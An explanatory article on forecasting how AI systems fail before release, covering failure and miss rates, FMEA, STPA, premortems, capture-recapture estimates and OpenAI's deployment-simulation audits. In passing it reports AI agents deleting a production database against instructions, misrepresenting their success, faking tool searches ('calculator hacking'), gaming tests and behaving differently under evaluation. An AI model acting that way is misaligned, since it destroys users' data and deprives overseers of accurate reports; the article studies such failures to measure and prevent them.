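# Pre-deployment failure analysis of AI systems: methods, base rates and recurring design

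## What an analysis before release must show

Pre-deployment failure analysis is an attempt to predict how an AI system will fail, how often, and how many of its failures the people checking its output will miss. Developers do it before they release a model, and organisations that buy AI systems do it before they give them to staff or customers. It covers ordinary errors, such as a wrong drug dose in a letter, and undesired behaviour, such as an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) deleting a file without permission. Whether a model might deliberately evade its overseers is a separate question with its own methods.

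The practice descends from reliability engineering. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) describes the classical method as a way to establish "how items or processes might fail to perform their function", so that people can treat the problem in time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) extend such methods to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They hold that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and documented evidence. A good test score is at most part of that evidence. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list systems that did well in internal assessments and then failed in use, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

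### The terms, in one example

An imaginary network of clinics uses an AI system to draft 200,000 replies to patients a month. A clinician checks each draft before it goes out. All the network's figures are invented.

Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines a failure in the engineering sense as a "loss of ability to perform as required" (*failure*, 2015). Somebody therefore has to write down what is required. The clinics might count a draft as a dangerous failure if a patient who followed it could come to serious harm. Pan and colleagues would go further and also count a correct answer that rests on unsound reasoning as a failure, but they would count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and hands the case to a person. The clinics could reasonably reject the first rule, since the patient is unharmed. But they have to decide before they start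 counting, because the decision changes every failure rate they calculate.

Electropedia defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". Drafting a dose ten times too high is one failure mode, and telling a patient with chest pain to wait for an appointment is another. The deployment context is everything the system operates among, which here means the patients and their messages, the link to the medical record, the system's instructions, and the clinicians and the time they have. The context matters because a failure can occur even when no part is broken. Pan and colleagues describe a failure in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it.

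The remaining terms are all frequencies, and they differ in what goes underneath the fraction.

| Term | Meaning | In the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | The share of uses in which a given failure mode occurs, with its unit | 1 dangerous draft per 1,000 replies, or 0.1% |
| Base rate | The frequency of an event in a defined reference class, as a starting estimate for a new case | Last year's model drafted dangerous replies at 0.12% in the same clinics, so the estimate for its successor starts there |
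| Prevalence | The share of items in front of a grader or reviewer that contain a failure | 0.1% in the clinicians' queue, but 50% in a training exercise with 50 bad drafts out of 100 |
| Miss rate | Of the items that do contain a failure, the share that a reviewer or grader passes as sound | Clinicians approve 140 of 200 dangerous drafts, or 70% |
| False alarm rate | Of the sound items, the share that a reviewer or grader wrongly flags | Clinicians flag 3,996 of 199,800 sound drafts, or 2% |

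The system's failure rate equals the prevalence of failures in the clinicians' queue only because clinicians see every draft. If software screened the drafts first and sent clinicians only the suspicious ones, prevalence in the queue would rise, but the system's failure rate would not change.

### Counting the failures that escape

An escaped failure is one that occurs in use and that review does not catch. The expected number follows from three quantities:

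escaped failures = uses × failure rate × miss rate

For the clinics, an error rate of 0.1% means that 200 of the 200,000 replies the system drafts each month are dangerous. Clinicians read every word and stop 60 of them. The other 140 (200,000 × 0.001 × 0.70) reach patients, which is more than four a day.

The formula omits the false alarm rate, which affects whether the review can last. At a false alarm rate of 2%, clinicians flag about 67 sound drafts for every dangerous one they stop. Pressure to flag fewer drafts would be understandable and could well raise the miss rate.

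Multiplying one overall failure rate by one overall miss rate also conceals something. With several failure modes, each with its own failure rate $f_i$ and miss rate $m_i$, the number of escapes in $N$ uses is

$$E = N \sum_i f_i m_i$$

Suppose the 200 dangerous drafts consist of 100 wrong doses, of which clinicians miss half, and 100 overlooked emergencies, of which they miss 90%. Then 50 + 90 = 140 drafts escape review. If a model update changes the mix to 50 wrong doses and 150 overlooked emergencies, 25 + 135 = 160 escape. The overall failure rate is still 0.1%, so an analysis that tracked only the total number of dangerous drafts would not show the increase.

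The result is also an average. If dangerous drafts arise independently, the monthly count will mostly fall between about 116 and 164. The count will vary more if failures cluster, as when one faulty reply template spoils a whole day's drafts. Pan and colleagues warn that field records can show this extra variation.

### Benchmarks, red teams and accident investigations

A capability benchmark measures a model's average score on a fixed set of tasks. It is useful for comparing models, but much less useful for predicting how a given system will fail. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, or a formatting error from a deleted file. To measure the first difference, they run each task several times, double the share of successful runs, subtract one, and square the result.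 A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks.

Two agents can both score 80% on ten tasks but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails the other two, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance of success on each task, its consistency is 0.36. A buyer can avoid giving the first agent the two tasks it fails, but someone has to check all of the second agent's work because it can fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability across 15 models and two benchmarks.

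Red teaming uses simulated attacks to find a system's vulnerabilities (*Reality Check*, 2025). *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), based on work at Microsoft, stresses attacking the whole product rather than the model alone. Red teaming is a productive way to find failure modes, including severe ones that might take years to appear in ordinary use. It cannot supply a failure rate, because the testers choose the inputs. If a red team gets a dangerous dose out of the clinics' system in 30 of 100 attempts, the failure mode exists, but the 30% depends on the team's skill and persistence and doesn't show how often a patient asking about ibuprofen will get one. For this reason, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the company's method for forecasting frequencies as a complement to red teaming.

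The third neighbour, failure analysis in classical engineering, is easily confused with pre-deployment failure analysis because the names are so similar, but it takes place after a failure. IISE's industrial engineering glossary, *Z94.16*, defines it as the systematic examination of a failed item to find the mechanism, cause and consequences of the failure. Such an investigation can explain one event in great detail. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, for example, an investigator could try to find the source of the error, but that one case would not show how many other customers had received correct answers. Pan and colleagues therefore use accounts of incidents only to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

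### When a number can serve as a base rate

An analysis can usually take its first estimate of the failure rate from an earlier model, a similar product or a published measurement. Whether that estimate is usable depends on its reference class (which cases it describes), its denominator (how many cases there were) and its unit (what counts as one case).

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, offer a good model. Their rates describe ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, from users who allow the company to use their data. They exclude business accounts, programmers' access and conversations with file attachments, and say that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. The denominator is about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The unit is the last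 reply in a conversation, and they give rates per 100,000. The rates therefore do not cover, for instance, a clinic network whose patients attach photographs of rashes. The paper also compares its forecasts with a base-rate prediction that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the preceding model.

Failure rates measured in different units cannot be compared directly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports that coding agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. One session can contain many replies, so converting this figure to a rate per reply requires an assumption about how failures cluster. If 0.1% of replies are dangerous and replies fail independently, a conversation with ten replies contains at least one dangerous reply with probability $1 - 0.999^{10}$, just under 1%. If instead a single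 misread record makes all ten replies dangerous, the rate per conversation stays near 0.1%.

Some widely available percentages measure how many organisations have had failures, not how often a system fails. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites an October 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, in which 42% of respondents who test AI before release said that failures had slipped past the tests. About half of those reached customers. The survey relies on staff describing their own organisations. It counts a company with one escaped failure in ten million uses the same as a company with thousands, and the number of uses is not reported.

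The omission matters because a heavily used system will almost certainly fail at least once. If each use fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ uses is $1-(1-p)^N$. If the same system fails once per million uses, a company with 100,000 uses a year has about a 10% chance of at least one failure that year, and a company with five million uses has a chance above 99%. The 42% figure is therefore compatible with almost any failure rate, and the clinics could not use it in the formula.

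The figure is also unstable as a count of organisations. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in the August wave of the survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said a failure had passed the tests and reached customers within the previous twelve months. If Kota's "about half" refers to respondents, the comparable share in October was about 21%. The two twelve-month periods overlap by ten months, so a real fall of that size is hard to believe. Differences in wording and in who answered are more likely explanations, since the August sample was 140 self-selected readers and panel members.

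### "We tested it, so we know what will happen in use"

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests but no longer stored data. Nobody had written down that a database must keep what users put into it. The test data also followed a predictable pattern, far more regular than real users' data would be, so the program calculated each expected answer instead of looking it up.

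The developers in that story could truthfully have said they had tested the system, but forecasting what happens in use requires five further premises.

1. The list of failure modes is complete enough. A mode that nobody listed adds nothing to the forecast, however common it is. Suppose the clinics' system sometimes confuses a parent with the child whose account the parent is using, and that this produces a dangerous draft in 0.05% of replies. That is 100 drafts a month beyond the 200 in the forecast, and at the same miss rate 70 of them reach patients.

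2. Rates measured in testing carry over to use. Williams and colleagues observe that developers often pick test prompts because they are difficult or likely to provoke a failure, and that models sometimes infer that they are under evaluation and behave differently. The error can run in either direction: Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Even a test with no failures at all only puts a ceiling on the failure rate, at a height that depends on the number of trials.

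3. The labels are right. Every measured rate is a count of labels that a person or a grader has assigned. If the clinics' 0.1% came from a grader that recognises only half of the dangerous drafts and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 0.2%, and 280 dangerous replies a month reach patients.

4. Reviewers catch the share assumed. Had the clinics' managers supposed that clinicians miss one dangerous draft in ten, they would have forecast 20 escapes a month. Nothing in a test of the model could have corrected them, since the miss rate is a fact about clinicians at work and only a study of clinicians can measure it.

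5. Nothing relevant has changed since. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as valid only while the operating conditions stay materially the same, and say that it expires when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change. For the clinics, a new record system would be enough, and so might a winter in which each clinician has twice as many drafts to read.

The premises need not all hold exactly. A developer can accept a test that overstates the failure rate, so long as the forecast does not lead it to reject a system that would have been safer than the existing practice. Underestimates are dangerous, and they compound because the formula multiplies its terms. If the clinics had estimated a failure rate of 0.05% and a miss rate of 35%, each half the true value, they would have forecast 35 escapes a month instead of 140. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the forecast may match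 the count for a while even though both terms are wrong. It then fails when somebody improves the grader or the clinics hire new reviewers, and the earlier match does not help identify which term caused the error.

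## Listing the ways a system can fail, and estimating what the list omits

The first premise is that the list of failure modes is complete enough. To test it, an analyst needs a way to produce the list and an estimate of how much it omits. Engineers have had systematic methods for listing failure modes since the 1940s. Estimating the omissions is harder, and experiments with hospital teams suggest that the omissions are large.

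### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the oldest of these methods, dates back to a 1949 US military procedure, according to CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide for AI developers from Australia's national science agency. A team maps the process, asks what could go wrong at each step, and lists each possible failure in a row of a table with its causes and effects. It then scores each row for severity (how much harm the failure does), occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time, so a high score is bad). The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) and deals with the highest numbers first.

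The clinics' map might run from the patient's message through the retrieval of the medical record and the model's draft to the clinician's approval. They could score failures on the scales used in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021), a study of dispensing at a Sri Lankan hospital. Severity runs from 1 (no effect) to 5 (death or major permanent loss of function). Occurrence is 1 for yearly, 2 for monthly, 3 for weekly, 4 for daily and 5 for hourly. The detection score reflects whether staff will catch the error before it reaches the patient, and is 1 for always, 2 for likely, 3 for unlikely and 4 for never.

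| Failure mode | Possible cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft tells a patient with chest pain to wait for an appointment | The symptom comes late in a long message | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| Draft gives last year's opening hours | The system retrieves an old web page | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 |
| Draft gives a dose ten times too high | The model misreads a decimal point | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
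| Draft recommends a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy | Only a scanned letter mentions the pregnancy | 5 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

The chest pain row gets 5 for severity because the patient could die, 4 for occurrence because 100 overlooked emergencies a month is about three a day, and 3 for detection because clinicians catch only one in ten. The row for wrong doses is harder to score because clinicians catch half of them, and the scale has nothing between "likely" and "unlikely". The team chose 2, which gives an RPN of 32 and ranks wrong doses below opening hours, so the clinics would correct their opening hours first. A score of 3 would have raised the RPN to 48 and put wrong doses ahead.

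That absurd ranking comes from multiplying ordinal scores, which put things in order without measuring the distance between them. On the occurrence scale, frequency rises by a factor of 12 from yearly to monthly, about 4 from monthly to weekly, and 24 from daily to hourly. A daily failure happens about 30 times as often as a monthly one, yet its score of 4 is only twice the monthly score of 2. The problem is worse for severity, because nobody knows how many wrong opening hours are as bad as one death, yet the multiplication treats a death as two and a half times as severe as one such error.

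*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) lists further objections from an engineering paper by Bowles. When each scale has ten points, the RPN can take only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000, and 24 different combinations of scores give an RPN of 60. Small disagreements about scores also have uneven effects. Rows scored 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8 both have an RPN of 192, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first and only 24 to the second. The gaps between possible values do little harm if a team only wants a ranking. The uneven effects matter more, because teams often disagree by a point or more. The RPN never misorders two rows when one is at least as bad as the other on all three scales. It goes wrong when one failure is more severe and the other more frequent, which is the comparison people most need help with.

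Several alternatives avoid multiplying the scores. Anjalee and colleagues discussed corrective action for modes that scored 3 or more on any one scale, a rule that would include the pregnancy row despite its place at the bottom of the clinics' list. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, used a matrix common in British hospitals, which gives every pair of likelihood and severity a colour from green to red. People choose the colour of each cell, so the matrix can rate a rare death as worse than an hourly nuisance. The joint FMEA handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the RPN with a similar lookup table in 2019.

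Measured rates are better still, when available, because multiplying a failure rate by a miss rate gives the rate of failures that go uncaught. The clinics can report that 50 wrong doses and 90 overlooked emergencies go uncaught each month, state how severe each is, and let the people accountable for the decision weigh them. Before any testing they won't have those rates, but they can use the scores as a rough guide to what to measure first.

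### Failures that no single row contains

FMEA works upwards from individual parts and steps. CSIRO warns that it therefore misses complex failures of the whole system, and that its quality depends on the team's expertise. Methods that start from other points find different failures.

To build a fault tree, the analyst writes the harm to avoid at the top, such as "a patient takes a dangerous dose on the system's advice", and works down through the events that could cause it. The analyst joins events with AND if all of them must happen, or with OR if any one is enough. In the clinics, the top event requires a wrong dose in the draft AND a clinician who approves it. Suppose the managers add a program that recalculates every dose and misses 2% of the wrong ones. Clinicians miss half, so if the two checks fail independently, one wrong dose in 100 gets past both.

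Drawing the tree would show that some causes appear under every branch. If someone has typed a child's weight in pounds into a field for kilograms, the model calculates the dose from that weight, the program recalculates it from the same weight, and the clinician compares the draft with the same record. If this affects 20 replies a month, multiplying the miss rates gives one escape every five months, but the true figure would be close to 20 a month. An FMEA team might well list the wrong weight as a row, but it would tend to give that row a good detection score because of the two checks, even though both depend on the faulty record.

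System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does not look for broken parts. The analyst names the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who controls what, and on what information. Then the analyst takes each control action and asks whether harm could follow if the controller

- does not give it,
- gives it when it is unsafe,
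- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

In the clinics, a clinician's approval is a control action, and asking what happens if it comes too late reveals a failure. A patient writes in the morning about mild stomach pain, and the model drafts sensible advice to rest. At noon the patient writes again to say the pain has become severe. At five o'clock a clinician opens the first draft, finds it a good answer to the first message, and approves it. The model, the clinician and the software each did their job, so a team asking how each step could fail would struggle to list this failure. In STPA, the team also asks why the controller might act unsafely. Here, the approval screen shows only the message that the draft answers. STPA gives no probabilities, so someone still has to find out how often patients write twice.

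A premortem brings out what people know but would otherwise not say. In the version psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down possible causes, including ones they would normally keep back out of politeness or for political reasons, and the group then reads them out in turn. The online chapter *The premortem* retells Klein's example of a military planning project, in which a previously silent member revealed that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. In the clinics, a nurse might write that colleagues will approve drafts in batches at the end of a shift because management has set them a target. An FMEA team could list "clinician does not read the draft", but it might score the row as rare if the manager who set the target is in the room.

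The 30% figure usually cited for premortems is weaker evidence than it sounds. Klein wrote that a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that imagining an event as already past "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *The premortem* points out that the experimenters counted reasons. People who took the outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who took it as merely possible, and nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health services paper that used a version of the premortem, overstates the result further by crediting the 1989 experiment with a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

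Later experiments, described in the same chapter, tested premortems more directly. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for an influenza lockdown, and found that a premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. That is useful against overconfidence but does not show that the students found the right problems. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff assessed the quality of the risks people found. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert scorers judged that premortem teams produced more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also better at naming severe risks that the planners of the real project had missed. These results are encouraging, but a study with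 about 20 teams and one scenario cannot reliably measure how much a premortem adds.

### Applying the methods to AI

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to organisations that run several AI agents together. It describes six failure modes that arise between agents, so an FMEA of each agent in turn would probably miss them. The clinics might, for example, use one agent to sort messages, another to write drafts and a third to do a first check of the drafts. If all three run on similar models, they may share a weakness, so that the checking agent misses the same emergencies as the drafting agent. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. Agents can also convince each other of an error, lose information as they pass a case along, or amplify one agent's mistake through the whole chain.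 One agent may wrongly assume that another has already seen the patient's allergies. Agents may also each pursue a sensible target, such as a short queue, but together serve the patient badly.

Such a list is a good source of questions for an FMEA or an STPA. Reid and colleagues leave it to the organisation to judge how severe each failure is, since that depends on the use, and they recommend building evidence in stages, from simulation to gradually wider exposure. They cover only agents under one organisation's control. If the clinics' agents had to negotiate with a pharmacy's agents, there would be more failure modes to look for.

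Staff time is one reason to let language models draft the analysis. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, reviewed published hospital FMEAs and found that they took an average of eight 90-minute meetings with an average of eight participants, or 96 hours of staff time per analysis (quoted in Westgard, 2012, *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*). A model can produce a first table in minutes.

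Engineers have tested part of the task by having models extract failure modes from 100 reviews by car owners. Two human experts read the same reviews, and GPT-4o rated how closely each model's answers matched theirs. It rated the match as substantial for 91% of reviews with GPT-4, 87% with GPT-4o and 80% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some of the disagreements arose because the experts had missed something, such as a complaint about poor handling in rain and snow. GPT-4o missed a complaint that three child seats would not fit in the back row.

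Current models are far stronger than these, but the test was also easier than a pre-release analysis. The car owners had already experienced and described the failures, whereas the clinics need to think of failures that nobody has reported yet. The models also proposed severity, occurrence and detection scores, which the engineers had no data to check. A drafted table can look finished even when its numbers are guesses. Running the same model twice does not replace a second team, because both runs are likely to omit the same failures.

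### How far separate teams agree

Two competent teams can use FMEA on the same process and produce very different lists, which suggests that each list misses much of what can go wrong. Shebl and colleagues had two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust analyse how staff prescribe, administer and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed about 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists, so each team missed about two thirds of what the other found. The teams shared 20% of the 83 distinct modes. The overlap is sometimes given as 17%, but that figure counts each shared mode twice in the total.

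The two teams' scores also agreed poorly. In Westgard's summary, one team's risk priority numbers (RPNs) added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518, and the teams did not agree on the five most important failures. They made 26 and 39 recommendations, with nine in common, so a hospital's spending on safety would have depended heavily on which team it asked.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with three years of the trust's incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had foreseen. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported type of incident. The teams may have missed omitted doses because a process map shows what people do, which makes it easy to overlook what a nurse fails to do. STPA might have caught the problem, because analysts using it consider what happens when a controller does not give an action.

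The teams' occurrence scores also bore little relation to how often staff reported each failure. This finding is less damaging because hospital staff do not report every incident, so a low count may not mean the failure was rare.

Potts and colleagues held two workshops on the same day at a British service for patients taking the anticoagulant warfarin. One group used a version of FMEA designed for healthcare. The other used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators go through the process asking questions such as "what if this did not happen?" The groups had matched professions, the same facilitators and the same diagram of the work, which should have made their lists more alike. The FMEA group found 72 hazards in six hours and the SWIFT group found 61 in two, but each group found fewer than half of the other's hazards. Of the 12 hazards that the FMEA group rated most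 serious, the SWIFT group partly identified five and missed the other seven.

More worrying, both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier investigations at the service had identified as a key problem. Potts and colleagues blame the diagram, which stopped at the boundary of the service. Someone in the FMEA workshop raised whether patients understand their treatment, but the group "parked" the point because it did not fit the structure of the exercise, and it never reached the final list. A map of an AI product that stops at the model's output would miss failures in the same way. No step on the clinics' map includes the parent, so the map would miss the failure that occurs when a parent reads "every six hours", in a correct reply about a child's fever, as "six times a day".

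Anjalee and colleagues report much better agreement between two teams, but their figure of 69 shared failure modes is impossible because the teams' lists contained only 48 and 42. Their table lists 24 modes as identified by both teams, which would be half of the longer list. Closer agreement would not be surprising, because all the participants were pharmacists in one department and the same researcher led every meeting. Even so, one team gave an RPN of 36 to copying a wrong dose onto a label, and the other gave it 6.

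These are reasons to have two or more groups work separately, preferably with different methods and boundaries, and then merge their lists. The separate lists are worth keeping because the overlap between them helps estimate what all the groups missed.

### Estimating how many modes both teams missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Capture-recapture works the same way for failure modes. Suppose one of the clinics' teams finds 30 modes, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's modes. If the second list is a fair sample of all the modes there are, the first team found half of those too, so there must be about 60. In general,

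$$\hat{T} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of shared modes. The teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 distinct modes, which leaves about 18 unseen. Chance alone makes the total uncertain, by roughly 16 in either direction.

For the two antibiotic teams, 50 × 50 / 17 gives about 147 modes. The teams listed 83 between them, so they would have missed 44%. That is close to the 41% of incidents that neither team had foreseen, but the agreement is partly luck, because the first figure is a share of modes and the second is a share of only 22 incidents. Potts and colleagues used a variant of the formula that corrects for small samples and estimated that the warfarin service had about 190 hazards, of which the two workshops had found about 110.

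These estimates are usually too low because they assume that a mode on one list is no more likely than any other mode to be on the second list. In practice, some modes are more obvious than others, so both teams tend to find the same ones. Suppose the clinics' system has 150 failure modes, and ten are so obvious that any team would list them. Of the other 140, one team finds 20 and the other finds 14, and we would expect them to share 20 × 14 / 140 = 2 by chance. The lists then have 30 and 24 entries with 12 in common, as before, so the formula still gives an estimate of 60 failure modes instead of 150.

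Teams with shared training and shared diagrams tend to find the same failure modes and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate of what remains too low. The estimate also excludes modes that neither team could have found, such as a missed handover when the diagram leaves out handovers. It is therefore safer to read the result as a minimum. Two lists drafted by the same language model would overlap heavily, wrongly suggesting that little remained to find.

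The estimate can also be too high. If a team of clinicians and a team of programmers each look only at what they know, their lists will overlap less than chance would produce, which inflates the estimate. Matching failures too strictly also inflates it. In the warfarin study, two researchers independently judged which hazards matched and agreed only moderately, and they later added a category for partial matches. The published estimate of 190 counts each partial match as half a match. The same formula gives about 150 if partial matches count fully and about 258 if they are excluded.

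### Estimating how many failures belong to missing modes

A count of missing modes does not reveal how much they matter. Eighteen unseen modes could account for 1% of the clinics' dangerous drafts or for a third of them. An estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing, addresses the second quantity. It needs a sample of actual failures, sorted by type. The share of future failures that will be of a type not yet seen is approximately

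$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is now the number of failures in the sample and $n_1$ the number of types that occur in it exactly once.

Suppose the clinics run a trial in which clinicians carefully read every draft and collect 200 dangerous ones. They sort these into 31 types, of which eight occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of dangerous drafts whose type is missing from the list is 8/200, or 4%. At 200 dangerous drafts a month, that would be about eight a month.

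If type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all failures, then $N$ independent failures include none of that type with probability $(1-p_i)^N$. The expected share of failures belonging to unseen types is therefore $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$. The expected number of types seen exactly once is $\sum_i N p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$. Dividing this by $N$ gives $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$, which is the expected unseen share after $N-1$ failures. With 200 failures, the difference between the two shares is negligible. Unlike capture-recapture, this argument does not require types to be equally easy to find.

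The estimate requires the failures to be a random sample from use. Failure modes listed in a brainstorm have no frequencies, and a red team's successes reflect what the red team chose to try. Failures that arrive in clusters make the estimate too low, because a new type that produces a dozen bad drafts in one afternoon no longer counts as a type seen once. The clinicians also have to recognise unfamiliar types of failure as failures. The estimate doesn't measure severity, so the missing 4% could all be harmless or could include a failure that kills somebody.

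### OpenAI's threshold for new failure types

An automated grader that checks only for listed kinds of misbehaviour cannot discover new ones. Williams and colleagues used such a grader to track 20 categories for GPT-5.4, so they needed a separate audit to look for behaviour outside those categories. They preregistered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations above a stated rate. After release, they tested it by auditing about 700,000 real conversations.

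The stated rate comes from asking how common a type must be before the audit could hardly fail to find it. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would find any type that occurred at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for at most 10 new types, and accepted a 5% risk of missing any type above the threshold. Dividing the 5% equally leaves each type a risk of 0.5%. The threshold is the smallest rate $\theta$ at which

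$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10] \le \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005$$

For events this rare, the number of occurrences follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, with mean $\lambda = 700{,}000 \times \theta$. The condition becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!} \le 0.005$$

which holds once $\lambda$ reaches about 20. A type expected to occur 10 times would fall short of 10 in almost half of all samples, so the expected number has to be twice the required number to make a shortfall that unlikely. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 0.0000286, or 0.00286%, which is one conversation in 35,000.

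The audit found no new type of misbehaviour. If the assumptions hold, GPT-5.4 had no unlisted type more common than the threshold in the conversations OpenAI sampled from. This is a strong result for a product of ordinary risk, but in the clinics, at 200,000 replies a month, a dangerous type just under the threshold would still produce nearly six drafts a month.

The result depends far more on the assumption that the audit never misses a type with 10 occurrences than on the assumed number of new types. Allowing for 100 new types instead of 10 would raise the required $\lambda$ only from 20 to about 24, and the threshold to 0.0034%. But if the audit recognises each occurrence with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, and one recognition is enough, it would miss a type with 10 occurrences with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. To reduce that to 0.5%, it would have to recognise each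 occurrence with a probability of about 41%.

Even this calculation overstates how well the audit detects failures, since its misses are unlikely to be independent. If an auditing model does not classify some behaviour as wrong, it will pass every example of it, even in a sample of seven million. The result also depends on how people judge what counts as new. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator and behaved as if it had done a search. OpenAI treats this as a separate type of failure, but its list also has a category for misstating or inventing the results of tools. If the judges had put calculator hacking in that category, they would have found no new type of failure in GPT-5.1.

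Calculator hacking is also the only test of the audit's sensitivity. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have discovered it before the release of GPT-5.1, but they call this limited evidence because it concerns one relatively common behaviour. In later models, calculator hacking occurred in 11 to 35 of every 100,000 replies, which is 4 to 12 times the threshold. One success in one attempt is very weak evidence about the types that matter here. At the usual 5% significance level, it does not rule out the possibility that the audit finds only one type in 20.

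The developer could test this directly with little effort by inventing 20 kinds of misbehaviour that are new to the audit, hiding 10 examples of each among ordinary conversations, and counting how many kinds the audit detects. If it detected all 20, the developer could be 95% confident that it detects at least 86% of similar kinds. Any kind it missed could go unnoticed in an audit of 700,000 conversations.

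## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

Even a complete list of failure modes does not show how common each one will be. Developers usually estimate this by running the model on test prompts and counting the failures. This assumes that the measured rates carry over to real use, and for most safety tests they do not. In 2026 OpenAI published a method meant to close this gap, with mixed results so far. In this method, a new model answers messages that real users sent to an earlier one.

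### Why hard prompts give the wrong rate

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives two estimates of how often GPT-5.5 breaks the company's harassment policy. On prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly, GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the time. In a broadly representative sample of ChatGPT conversations, the estimate was 0.056%, about 300 times lower. OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

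No fixed factor converts a model's failure rate on hard prompts into its failure rate in real use. In Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4, the rate on hard prompts is about 60 times the rate in real use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for graphic violence. For non-violent wrongdoing, the model failed on none of the hard prompts but in 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

The factor varies because a failure rate is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one comes up. Suppose 1% of the clinics' messages come from patients who take several interacting drugs, and the system drafts a dangerous reply to 5% of those messages and to 0.05% of the rest. Its failure rate in use is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.05%, or about 0.1%, while a test made up of the difficult messages would give 5%. Now suppose a new model halves the failure rate on the difficult messages and triples it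 on the rest. The test result improves from 5% to 2.5%, but the rate in use rises to about 0.17%. Hard prompts also favour the new model because developers collected them from the failures of old ones, so a model with just as many weaknesses in different places would get a better score.

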